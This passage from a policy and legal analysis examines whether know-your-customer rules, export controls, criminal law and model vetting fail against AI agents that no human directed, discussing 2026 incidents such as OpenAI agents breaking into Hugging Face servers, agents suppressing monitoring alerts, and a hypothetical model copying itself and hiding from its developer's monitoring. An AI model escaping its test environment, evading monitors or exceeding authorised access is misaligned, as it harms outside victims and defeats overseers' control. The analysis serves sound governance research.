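3. Weighting these by how common each kind is gives 0.9 × 0.0081 + 0.1 × 0.8145 = 0.0887, or about 8.9% of all attempts.

Each rule misses an average of 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 95% = 36.5% of attempts. An official who knew only that average would expect all four rules to miss 0.365⁴, or about 1.8%, of attempts, which is a fifth of the correct figure.

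The official mistakenly treats the rules as independent across all attempts, but they are independent only among attempts of the same kind. Once one rule has missed an attempt, the chance that the attempt was undirected rises from 10% to 26%, so the other rules are more likely to miss it too, even if no rule interferes with another.

The result depends heavily on how many attempts are undirected:

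| Undirected share of attempts | All four rules miss | Estimate from average miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 41.1% | 15.3% |

Each extra percentage point of undirected attempts adds about 0.8 points to the share of all attempts that get past all four rules. When only 1% of attempts are undirected, they make up half of those that get through.

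The same numbers illustrate Dung and Mai's advice. Adding a fifth rule like the other four would lower the total from 8.9% to 8.0%. A cruder rule that missed half of all attempts, whoever or whatever was behind them, would lower it to 4.4%, even though it would miss more attempts on average than any existing rule.

Nobody knows the real figures. The example depends heavily on the 95%, which assumes that every rule is nearly useless against undirected harm. It shows how bad the results would be if that assumption were true, but it is not evidence for the assumption.

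### The rules do not depend on the assumption equally

The main objection is that the rules may fail only partly, since the table of four claims shows that a licence requirement for chips needs no intent and a filter needs no human at all. In the example, if even one of the four rules missed just 30% of undirected attempts, as it does with human ones, the share of all attempts that get past every rule would fall from 8.9% to 3.3%. With two such rules, it would fall to 1.5%.

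Those who expect the rules to fail together can reply that a rule that doesn't require intent may still be useless if nothing triggers it. Sellers check customers, officials consider licences, and developers vet users when an outsider asks for something. Before the Hugging Face break-in, nobody made such a request, and OpenAI had switched its filters off.

This reply weakens the claim that the rules share one assumption, because it replaces that assumption with two. KYC rules, export controls and vetting did not apply because they require an outside customer, buyer or user. Criminal law does not require a customer, but it usually requires someone who intended the harm. Both were absent at Hugging Face, but one can be present without the other. If a stranger had rented the agents for an innocent purpose, there would have been a customer to check, who would presumably have passed, but still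 no one who intended the harm. The break-in therefore shows clearly that four rules were no help in the same event, but less clearly that they failed for the same reason.

Whether the rules failed at all is also debatable. Officials designed KYC rules and export controls mainly to hinder hostile people and states, and it seems fair to judge the rules by how well they do that. The shared weakness is dangerous mainly if governments count these rules as protection against AI harm in general and build no other safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that misalignment and human misuse need not have the same causes or call for the same safeguards, but that anyone making claims about overall risk must also examine shared vulnerabilities.

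### Who holds the claim, and who has tested it

Nobody seems to have argued in print that all four kinds of rule assume a human wrongdoer and would therefore fail together. Several writers defend part of this claim, but mostly about criminal law, and a gap there doesn't imply a gap in export controls. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* likewise finds that no criminal offence squarely fits what OpenAI's agents did, and proposes a new corporate offence to fill the gap. Lopez is concerned only with agents that have no owner.

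Writers on AI governance more broadly find widespread weaknesses other than the assumption of a human wrongdoer. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) finds that frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act assume an agent's limits are settled once someone has configured and deployed it. Bollinger and colleagues hold that current frameworks are not designed for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its limits and nobody can promptly stop it. But they give a different reason for each framework. Risk-based regulation needs harms that regulators can foresee, ethics guidelines depend on companies complying voluntarily, and rules that improve through experience may come too late if the harm is irreversible. These frameworks could still fail in the same disaster, but correcting one assumption would not fix them all.

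*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this claim. It compares what must be true for each of five American proposals to succeed, including OpenAI's approach to risk and a California bill. It counts an assumption as shared if at least two proposals rely on it. All five rely on AI companies disclosing information about their work, and four rely on the government having enough technical talent. The California bill and a framework from Congress both rely on screening customers who buy computing power. The paper's tables of shared assumptions do not include a human wrongdoer.

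This is only weak evidence against the claim. Narayanan and colleagues analyzed each proposal by asking why to govern, what to govern, who should govern and how. None of these questions concerns who is likely to cause the harm, so they could easily have missed an assumption about wrongdoers. They also studied broad proposals, which contain many measures besides customer checks, such as safety standards for developers and monitoring of AI's effects. A false assumption could therefore weaken such a proposal less than it would weaken a customer check on its own.

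No one appears to have tested the claim across all four kinds of rule. Researchers could adapt Dung and Mai's grid by replacing the alignment techniques with the rules and the failure modes with real incidents. They would need some incidents that humans directed and some that no one directed, because only the comparison could show whether the rules do worse without a wrongdoer. They would also need to count the attempts that the rules prevented, which is difficult because people deterred by the law rarely leave a trace.

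## The case that a responsible company can always be found

Some lawyers and policy researchers think the 2026 break-ins should not be described as the work of rogue agents. People at a company chose the agents' goals, built the test environment and decided which safeguards to leave off. They may not have wanted to harm anyone, but civil courts, which order payments and changes of behaviour rather than prison, seldom require proof of intent to harm.

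On this view, only part of the human-wrongdoer assumption has to be true. The victim must be able to identify a company and make it pay, but nobody needs to have intended the harm. Civil liability would therefore be a further safeguard, although it isn't one of the four instruments and wouldn't help a cloud company or an export official spot trouble in advance.

### Decisions that people made

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) draws on a longer report that they published through Princeton University. It calls what went wrong "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards that a company can answer for. On this view, an agent that attacks an outside server is rather like a chemical that leaks from a badly kept tank, and investigators can ask who was in charge of the tank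 without a theory of the chemical.

Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from when OpenAI first saw forbidden internet access to when it discovered the last model still running. They stress that people at OpenAI twice let testing continue despite warnings, and they see no evidence that the agents were beyond control. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour, rather than from management's decisions, "risk building the company's defense for it".

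Others had made similar complaints. In July, Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) argued that self-serving hype about rogue AI was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticises a United Nations scientific panel for treating the break-in mainly as an alignment failure and neglecting corporate liability. OpenAI's own account has moved towards the panel's. The company at first saw the break-in primarily as a security issue, but by September, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributed the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

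The list of decisions is good evidence that people could have prevented the attack, but not that anyone chose it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore go too far when they call a model's outputs simply the result of human processes and decisions. Nobody at OpenAI decided, for example, that agents should join an attack they had recognised as outside their task. This does not defeat their argument, because a court can find a company careless without deciding whether anyone chose the attack.

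The advice to start from management's decisions also has a limit. To show that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack, a claimant needs evidence that its models were prone to such behaviour, and much of that evidence comes from research on misalignment.

### Civil claims that need no intent to harm

Five kinds of civil claim seem relevant, and none of them generally requires a wish to do harm.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Difficulty in a case like Hugging Face |
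|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the damage | Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interferes with something the public shares | A risk to computer networks is an unusual nuisance |
| Unfair competition | The company engaged in an unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | The claim does little to compensate the victim |
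| Product liability | A defective product caused the damage | The company never sold the model that did most of the harm |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the damage | A court would first have to put AI testing in this class |

Negligence is the most familiar claim and can be hard to prove. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under current law an AI developer is liable only if it failed to take a well-established precaution and the claimant can prove that the precaution would have prevented the injury. OpenAI has supplied some of that proof itself by estimating that the current version of the monitor it left off would have raised an alert before the break-in. The company could reply that its version at the time was worse, or that such monitoring was too new to be well established.

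The type of damage may be a bigger obstacle to recovering losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a huge gas leak sued for lost income. California's Supreme Court ruled that they could not recover it in a negligence claim, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A company whose staff spend weeks investigating a break-in might face the same argument, though it could answer that the intruders interfered with its own servers.

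Under strict product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service rather than a product, which largely ruled out such claims. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, describe courts moving away from that position in recent AI cases, including a 2025 ruling in a suit over a chatbot made by Character.AI. OpenAI already faces product liability claims. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges a defective design and a failure to warn. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a state lawsuit that combines strict liability with negligence and public nuisance.

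However, product liability generally applies to sellers, so this claim may have the same gap as a KYC rule when a developer runs its own unreleased model.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. Under the nuisance statute, a public official can ask a court to stop something that harms or endangers the community, such as a factory's fumes. California alleges that the way OpenAI tests its models threatens any computer or network connected to the internet.

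To show that the danger is continuing, California alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government databases that hold health information. It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public cannot easily judge how serious those cases were, and California accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details.

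California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", mostly because of what OpenAI knew. The state says OpenAI knew that its models could find new security flaws and often took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. It says the company nonetheless removed the models' safeguards, tested them in an environment that agents could escape from, and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also cites a later disclosure by OpenAI, made in October, that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

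Knowledge can matter in a nuisance case even though intent to harm does not. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. The court did not require proof that the manufacturers wanted to poison children. This may be why Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

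The unfair competition claim depends heavily on what OpenAI told people. California says the company misled the public by claiming that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The claim could succeed even if a judge thought the break-in was nobody's fault. But it would be weaker against a developer that had promised nothing, so on its own it might lead companies to say less about safety.

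OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said the company would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office.

The point about other labs would have mixed value as a legal defence. Common industry practice is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but an American appeals court still held the owners liable. If every major lab has identified the problem, any of them would also find it harder to call an attack unforeseeable.

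California dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, yet it repeatedly accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents. That accusation seems to conflict with the claim by Nguyen and colleagues that the agents were controllable. Both can be true if OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but for weeks did not know it needed to. In a negligence case, that would probably be worse for OpenAI than if no one could have stopped them.

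So far these are only allegations. If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits, but the suit doesn't seek damages for Hugging Face.

### Barring the defence that the AI acted on its own

California also bars the "rogue agent" excuse by law. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has applied to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a claimant. They may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a company's agent harasses departing customers, for example, the company cannot escape liability by showing that the agent acted autonomously.

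The section does not itself make the company liable, and the customer must still prove every element of an ordinary claim, such as carelessness, causation and damage. The company may also argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party shares the blame. A lawyer who cannot argue that the agent acted by itself could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. That argument becomes less convincing with each incident that developers publish.

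Because the section covers both developers and users, a victim may find more than one responsible company. If a bank's agent breaks into a supplier's system, the bank can blame the developer's training, and the developer can blame the bank's instructions. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents exist for settling such disputes or deciding how careful a developer has to be. The lack of precedent is awkward for the Trump administration, which prefers existing liability law to new safety rules.

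Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. It would clarify developers' liability for harm that their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters because people harmed by a wandering agent often have no contract with its developer. On the same day, a senior Senate Democrat proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Another bill would add criminal liability for hacking by agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

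### Whether autonomy leaves a gap in responsibility

Philosophers and lawyers have long worried about a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm that no human intended and nobody can fairly be blamed. Gervais and Nay accept the first part, that a machine can do harm no human intended. They ran two experiments on AI agents. One tested whether the agents kept pursuing a goal after repeated failures, and the other tested whether they invented negotiating strategies that no one had programmed. From these experiments and other evidence, they conclude that there is a real gap between what a human asks for and what the system does.

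Gervais and Nay argue that someone is still responsible, because the law has never treated intent as simply a fact about someone's mind. Courts use it to decide who should bear the consequences. They give the example of Zehmer, a Virginia farmer who signed a paper agreeing to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious to the buyer. Software can also make binding contracts in the United States without human review, because the decision to use the software supplies the necessary intent. Employers likewise have to pay for some acts of their employees that they neither foresaw nor wanted.

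An AI system can fit into this scheme without becoming a legal person. Gervais and Nay call it a phantom agent, meaning that its actions have effects but it is not itself held responsible for them, and they attribute its conduct to the humans or companies it acts for. Courts would use a set of factors to decide when to treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

This approach works best when the agent does roughly what its owner set it up to do. A company that uses an agent to buy supplies can reasonably be held responsible for the agent's purchases. But OpenAI set its agents to attack practice targets, and they attacked somebody else's servers. That is closer to an employee committing a crime on a work trip, and courts often disagree about whether the employer should pay in such cases. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that existing doctrines need some modification to fit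 AI.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks for other people. The law can either ascribe an intention, for instance by presuming that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions, or ignore intentions and apply a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. The people and companies behind the program must meet that standard.

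Under American defamation law, a politician who sues a newspaper over a false story must prove that the paper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents the story, the chatbot may have no state of mind, and the politician could lose for that reason alone. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the company behind the chatbot had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of such stories, much as a court asks whether a manufacturer designed a product safely.

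Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of the mistake of believing that a system without a mind cannot have intentions, and that responsibility must therefore always lead back to a human. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because both theories would hold the company liable for a break-in. Both also need a company to hold liable, and Gervais and Nay write specifically of "identifiable human principals". Their theory deals well with the problem of missing intent but doesn't cover a system that has no owner.

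### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage it causes however careful it was. A demolition firm that uses explosives usually has to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls even if it followed every rule. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes strict liability for advanced AI, on the ground that the technology creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no safeguard can fully remove. Hugging Face would not then have to prove that OpenAI ignored warnings or skipped an established precaution. Because the rule applies to an activity rather than a sale, it could also cover a developer's private tests.

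Some proposals go further and treat the AI's act as the company's own. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* drew the objection that this is like treating an animal's owner as if he had intentionally bitten the victim. The objection has some force against convicting a company of a crime, but much less against making it pay, since owners already pay for many injuries their animals cause.

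Under strict liability, a careful developer would pay for an accident just as a careless one would, and some developers might give up useful research, including safety tests like AISI's. Supporters of strict liability can answer that careful developers would have fewer accidents and therefore pay less.

### Damage that money cannot cover

Liability is imposed after the harm, too late to help a hospital whose systems are down. Supporters reply that companies take precautions because they expect to pay. The forum post's stated aim is to get companies to invest so much in safeguards that any fines stay far below their profits. A court can also act before the next incident, as California is asking one to do. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) consider how lawsuits can contribute to responsible AI development both before and after regulation arrives, which suggests that liability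 has a role even where safety rules exist.

The incentive weakens when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion and its tests have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $200 million a year. Society would gain from a safeguard that removed the whole risk for $1 billion a year, but the developer would spend five times as much on it as it expected to save.

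In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award extra, punitive damages when a company causes a modest harm that could easily have been too large for the company to pay for. In the example, the developer's calculation leaves out $1.8 billion of expected damage each year. If the same carelessness also causes a small incident once every ten years, adding $18 billion to the award for each one would make up the difference.

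American courts would probably refuse to award punitive damages as large as Weil proposes. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional. If the small incident did $10 million of damage, Weil's award would be 1,800 times the loss. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards before anything went wrong, but no insurer could cover $2 trillion either.

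The last difficulty is finding the company. In all the main cases of 2026, victims or investigators eventually traced the agents to an owner, and California's complaint names 100 unknown defendants, "Does 1–100", so that others can be added later. Tracing an agent would fail if it had no owner, and might not help if the owner existed only on paper. Gervais and Nay point out that in several US states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A victim could sue such a company and win, but the company might have no money to pay.

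Supporters of liability can reply that somebody must have trained the model, so the victim could sue the developer instead. The victim would first have to prove which developer it was, and Hugging Face found out only when OpenAI contacted it.

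## The case that controls on chips, computing and model access work whoever the wrongdoer is

Courts usually act after the damage is done, but governments and developers use know-your-customer rules, export controls and access restrictions to act earlier, by keeping something scarce out of reach. A locked medicine cabinet stops a curious toddler as well as a thief. Like the toddler, an AI agent that no human directed may not be trying to hurt anyone, but it needs chips, servers and a capable model, and a control on any of these might stop it.

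How far this argument applies depends on whether a rule secures the resource itself or only screens the people who ask for it. American rules and proposals include both approaches.

### Checking the customers of cloud companies

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and most developers rent them from cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government use these companies as a checkpoint.

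Under their scheme, checks would start when a customer had bought about as much computing as OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Cloud companies bill by the chip and the hour, so they can work out roughly how much computing each customer has bought. They would watch for customers who reached 50% and then 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any who crossed it without passing the checks.

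The company would verify who the customer was, who ran it and who owned at least a quarter of it. It would also ask roughly what the computing was for, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Most of the suggested warning signs concern the customer's identity, such as ties to a country of concern. But one is a request for far more computing power than developers normally use for the most advanced models. That sign would be the same whether the customer was a spy, a careless start-up or an AI agent.

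In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They propose making sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Such an agent would then fail because it had no company registration, even if nobody had noticed what it was doing.

The scheme also deals mainly with training. Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover the computing power used to run finished models, though they suggest that governments might oversee it later. An agent that attacks a server is a finished model being run, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

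In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule with a lower threshold, which a foreign customer would meet by opening or keeping an account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would cover any American company that rents out servers, storage or similar infrastructure, even for a free trial. The company would have to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. It would also have to verify the identity of the customer and any foreign owner with a stake of at least 25%, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. The remaining duties would not apply once the company had established that the customer and its owners were American.

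A second duty is closer to a control on the resource. A cloud company would have to tell the department within 15 days if it had "knowledge" of a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for hacking. The duty would apply even if the customer had no plan to hack anyone, because it depends on what the model could do.

"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, which officials may infer when someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A cloud company that chose never to ask what a suspicious customer was training could count as knowing. The definition concerns what the seller knows about the deal, so it can be met even when nobody wants to do harm.

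The cloud company would also face the penalties. It would break the rule if, for example, it failed to set up an identification programme or to report a training run it should have known about. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected that intentional or knowing breaches could bring criminal penalties, while unintentional ones would more often bring civil penalties. A company that followed the procedures would apparently not break the rule just because a properly verified customer's agent later attacked someone.

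An exemption in the proposal fits AI agents better than the main rule does. Officials could excuse a cloud company from the identity checks if it ran a good enough programme for detecting abuse. The programme would look for warning signs, such as unusual activity or a report that someone had taken over a customer's account. The company could then change passwords or suspend the account. It could do all this without a human suspect. But the programme would be voluntary, so a company could choose to check customers' identities instead.

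None of this appears to be in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version seems to have followed. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said it was for reporting "bad actors", a phrase that assumes a human wrongdoer.

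Even a binding rule might take years to have much effect. Egan and Heim note that American regulators did not enforce similar reporting duties on banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers also became more evasive, and some split large deposits into small ones to stay under the reporting threshold. Someone buying computing power could do the same by spreading a project across several cloud companies.

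### Licences for chips and for distant data centres

Export controls can apply whoever receives the item. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an American exporter has to ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Sometimes the item and its destination are enough to require a licence. An exporter needs one to send an advanced AI chip to a hospital in China, just as it would to send one to a military laboratory there.

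An exporter may need a licence because of who will use an item or how they will use it, even if the item could otherwise be exported without one. The Entity List names organisations that officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy, and an exporter generally needs a licence to supply them. Other controls apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, such as work on chemical weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the regulations, describes their definition of knowledge as similar to the one in its cloud proposal.

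Suppose a distributor misreads a customer's ownership records and ships 500 controlled chips without a licence to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. Officials can impose a civil penalty even if the mistake was honest. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted civil liability without proof of knowledge under an earlier export law. If a control applies only to exporters with knowledge, officials must still prove that knowledge. To convict the distributor of a crime, prosecutors would have to prove that it broke the rules wilfully. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

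Much of the system therefore works without a guilty mind, but it does need a person or company that exports something. The rules on AI chips also depend heavily on the recipient's nationality. Exporters need a licence to send the chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered there, even when the chips are going somewhere else. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that officials confirmed this last requirement in May.

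In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse licences to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and began judging applications case by case if they met certain conditions. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

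A stricter rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

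The same rule also covers renting. Since 2009 the bureau had held that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that an exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of how much calculation chips can do, which is about 760 H200 chips.

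This trigger depends on both a quantity and the customer's nationality. A data centre in Malaysia would have to check whether a large customer had a Chinese parent company, but not whether the customer's AI system was safe. An AI agent with no owner has no headquarters from which to determine a nationality.

Congress may go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would extend export law to cover a foreign person's use of controlled American technology over a network, where officials decide that this could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". If a foreign company carelessly set up an agent that then connected itself to controlled chips, the bill might cover that access because the company was negligent. The bill does not change the mental state required for a criminal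 conviction. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's page *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate's banking committee, and the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

### Vetted users of hacking-capable models

Developers decide for themselves who may use their models. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels of access to GPT-5.5 for security work. Ordinary customers got the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got looser ones for jobs such as analysing malicious software. A smaller group could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission.

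An organisation that applies may have to describe itself, its security skills and the defensive work it plans. Individuals must pass government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device. Members may not pass their access on to customers, and may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI, which now takes applications under the name Daybreak, acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

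Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only, and it also runs a verification programme called CVP. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing Anthropic's check at once but repeatedly failing OpenAI's. This is one person's complaint, and the researcher suspected a software bug, but it suggests that two developers can reach different decisions about the same applicant.

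Parts of OpenAI's terms apply even when nobody intends harm. Its "cyber abuse" policy covers hacking with malicious intent, but also hacking without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. An agent that moved from the system it was testing to someone else's server would break the policy even if its user did not know. If a third party then made a successful claim, the customer would have to cover OpenAI's costs. This duty covers "any use" of the customer's access credentials that violates the terms. It protects OpenAI rather than the victim, but it gives customers a financial reason to watch their agents.

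The vetting requires applicants to prove who they are and why they want the model, but this is little help in predicting what the model will do once it is running, as the British test of Mythos 5 showed.

### An agent on somebody else's account

Suppose a delivery company tells an agent to collect its competitors' prices. The agent needs more computing power, finds a password that an American design studio has published by mistake, and uses the studio's cloud account to rent 20 ordinary servers for $5,000 a month. It then uses the servers to break into a competitor's database, and nobody at the delivery company or the studio knows what it has done.

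The 2024 cloud proposal would not require an identity check here because the studio is American. Even if the studio were foreign, it would have passed the check when it opened the account, and its name, address and payment details would still be correct. Some companies that commented on an earlier outline of the proposal warned that malicious hackers were clever enough to avoid verification, but this agent would not need to avoid it because the studio would already have been verified.

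Egan and Heim's threshold would not catch the agent either. At $5,000 a month, the agent would take more than 800 years to spend the $50 million that GPT-4 cost to train. Their scheme was not intended for purchases this small, and lowering the threshold enough to catch such purchases would mean investigating a large share of the world's businesses.

Export officials would have nothing to license, because ordinary servers don't contain restricted chips, these servers never leave the country, and no foreign company is renting them.

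Whether an access restriction helps depends on where the model runs. If the agent uses a model through the developer's service, the developer can filter the agent's requests and might refuse to help with the break-in. The developer can also close the delivery company's account if it notices something wrong. But if the delivery company has downloaded an open-weight model, it can run the agent without permission, and no developer can cut it off.

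The controls most likely to stop this agent are ordinary security measures. If the studio's cloud account had required a physical device as well as a password, the published password would probably have been useless. If the cloud company had monitored for unusual activity, it might have noticed a design studio suddenly renting 20 servers and scanning other companies' networks. Neither measure depends on who or what is misusing the account. But in the 2024 proposal, monitoring for abuse is the optional alternative to identity checks, and OpenAI's passkey requirement protects its own vetted accounts rather than accounts at cloud companies.

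### A misaligned system in its developer's own data centre

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model on its own chips. The model starts extra copies of itself on idle machines and hides them from the developer's monitoring. It has not attacked anyone outside the company, but the developer has lost track of part of its system.

There is no customer in this case. Even if the developer rented the chips, the 2024 proposal would exempt it as an American company. But under Egan and Heim's scheme, a large developer would cross the threshold, so the cloud company would have to verify it. The developer would pass, but the government could learn who was training the most powerful models. The government could also make access to computing power conditional on safe-development practices, so that the cloud company would check the developer's practices as well as its identity.

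Egan and Heim see a case for extending the scheme to technology companies that use their own chips. These companies would have to monitor their computing and keep records. Egan and Heim think the extension would probably need new legal authority. The developer would also have to report on itself, and in this example it doesn't know about the extra copies.

The chip rules applied before this point and allowed the developer to have the chips. The developer could also put some of them in a data centre in Singapore under the exemption for American companies. A Chinese developer without a licence might have fewer advanced chips, or none, and so less computing power for a system like this to grow.

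A control on exporting models might have helped if the system had copied itself abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to send the most advanced closed models to many countries. Officials might have treated the escape of such a model as an unlicensed export by its developer, although nobody tested that theory. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and the November regulations formally rescind it.

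Vetting users doesn't help either, because the developer decides who is vetted. The developer can limit the model to a few trusted employees, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and each of them may deserve that trust. Limits on the model itself would be more useful, such as denying it permission to start new programs on other machines. A developer can impose such limits on its own systems, but none of these American controls requires it to.

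### Fewer capable systems in fewer hands

Supporters of these controls can argue that the controls reduce the number of places where such a system could exist, whatever anyone's intentions. A country that can't buy advanced chips will have fewer powerful agents, and a model that only 50 vetted organisations may use can't go wrong at any other organisation. Supporters don't have to claim that an official or a cloud company would have caught either system.

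Suppose, for illustration, that 50 organisations run agents capable of breaking into outside computers, and that each has a 2% chance a year of causing serious harm that nobody directed. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With only five organisations it would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

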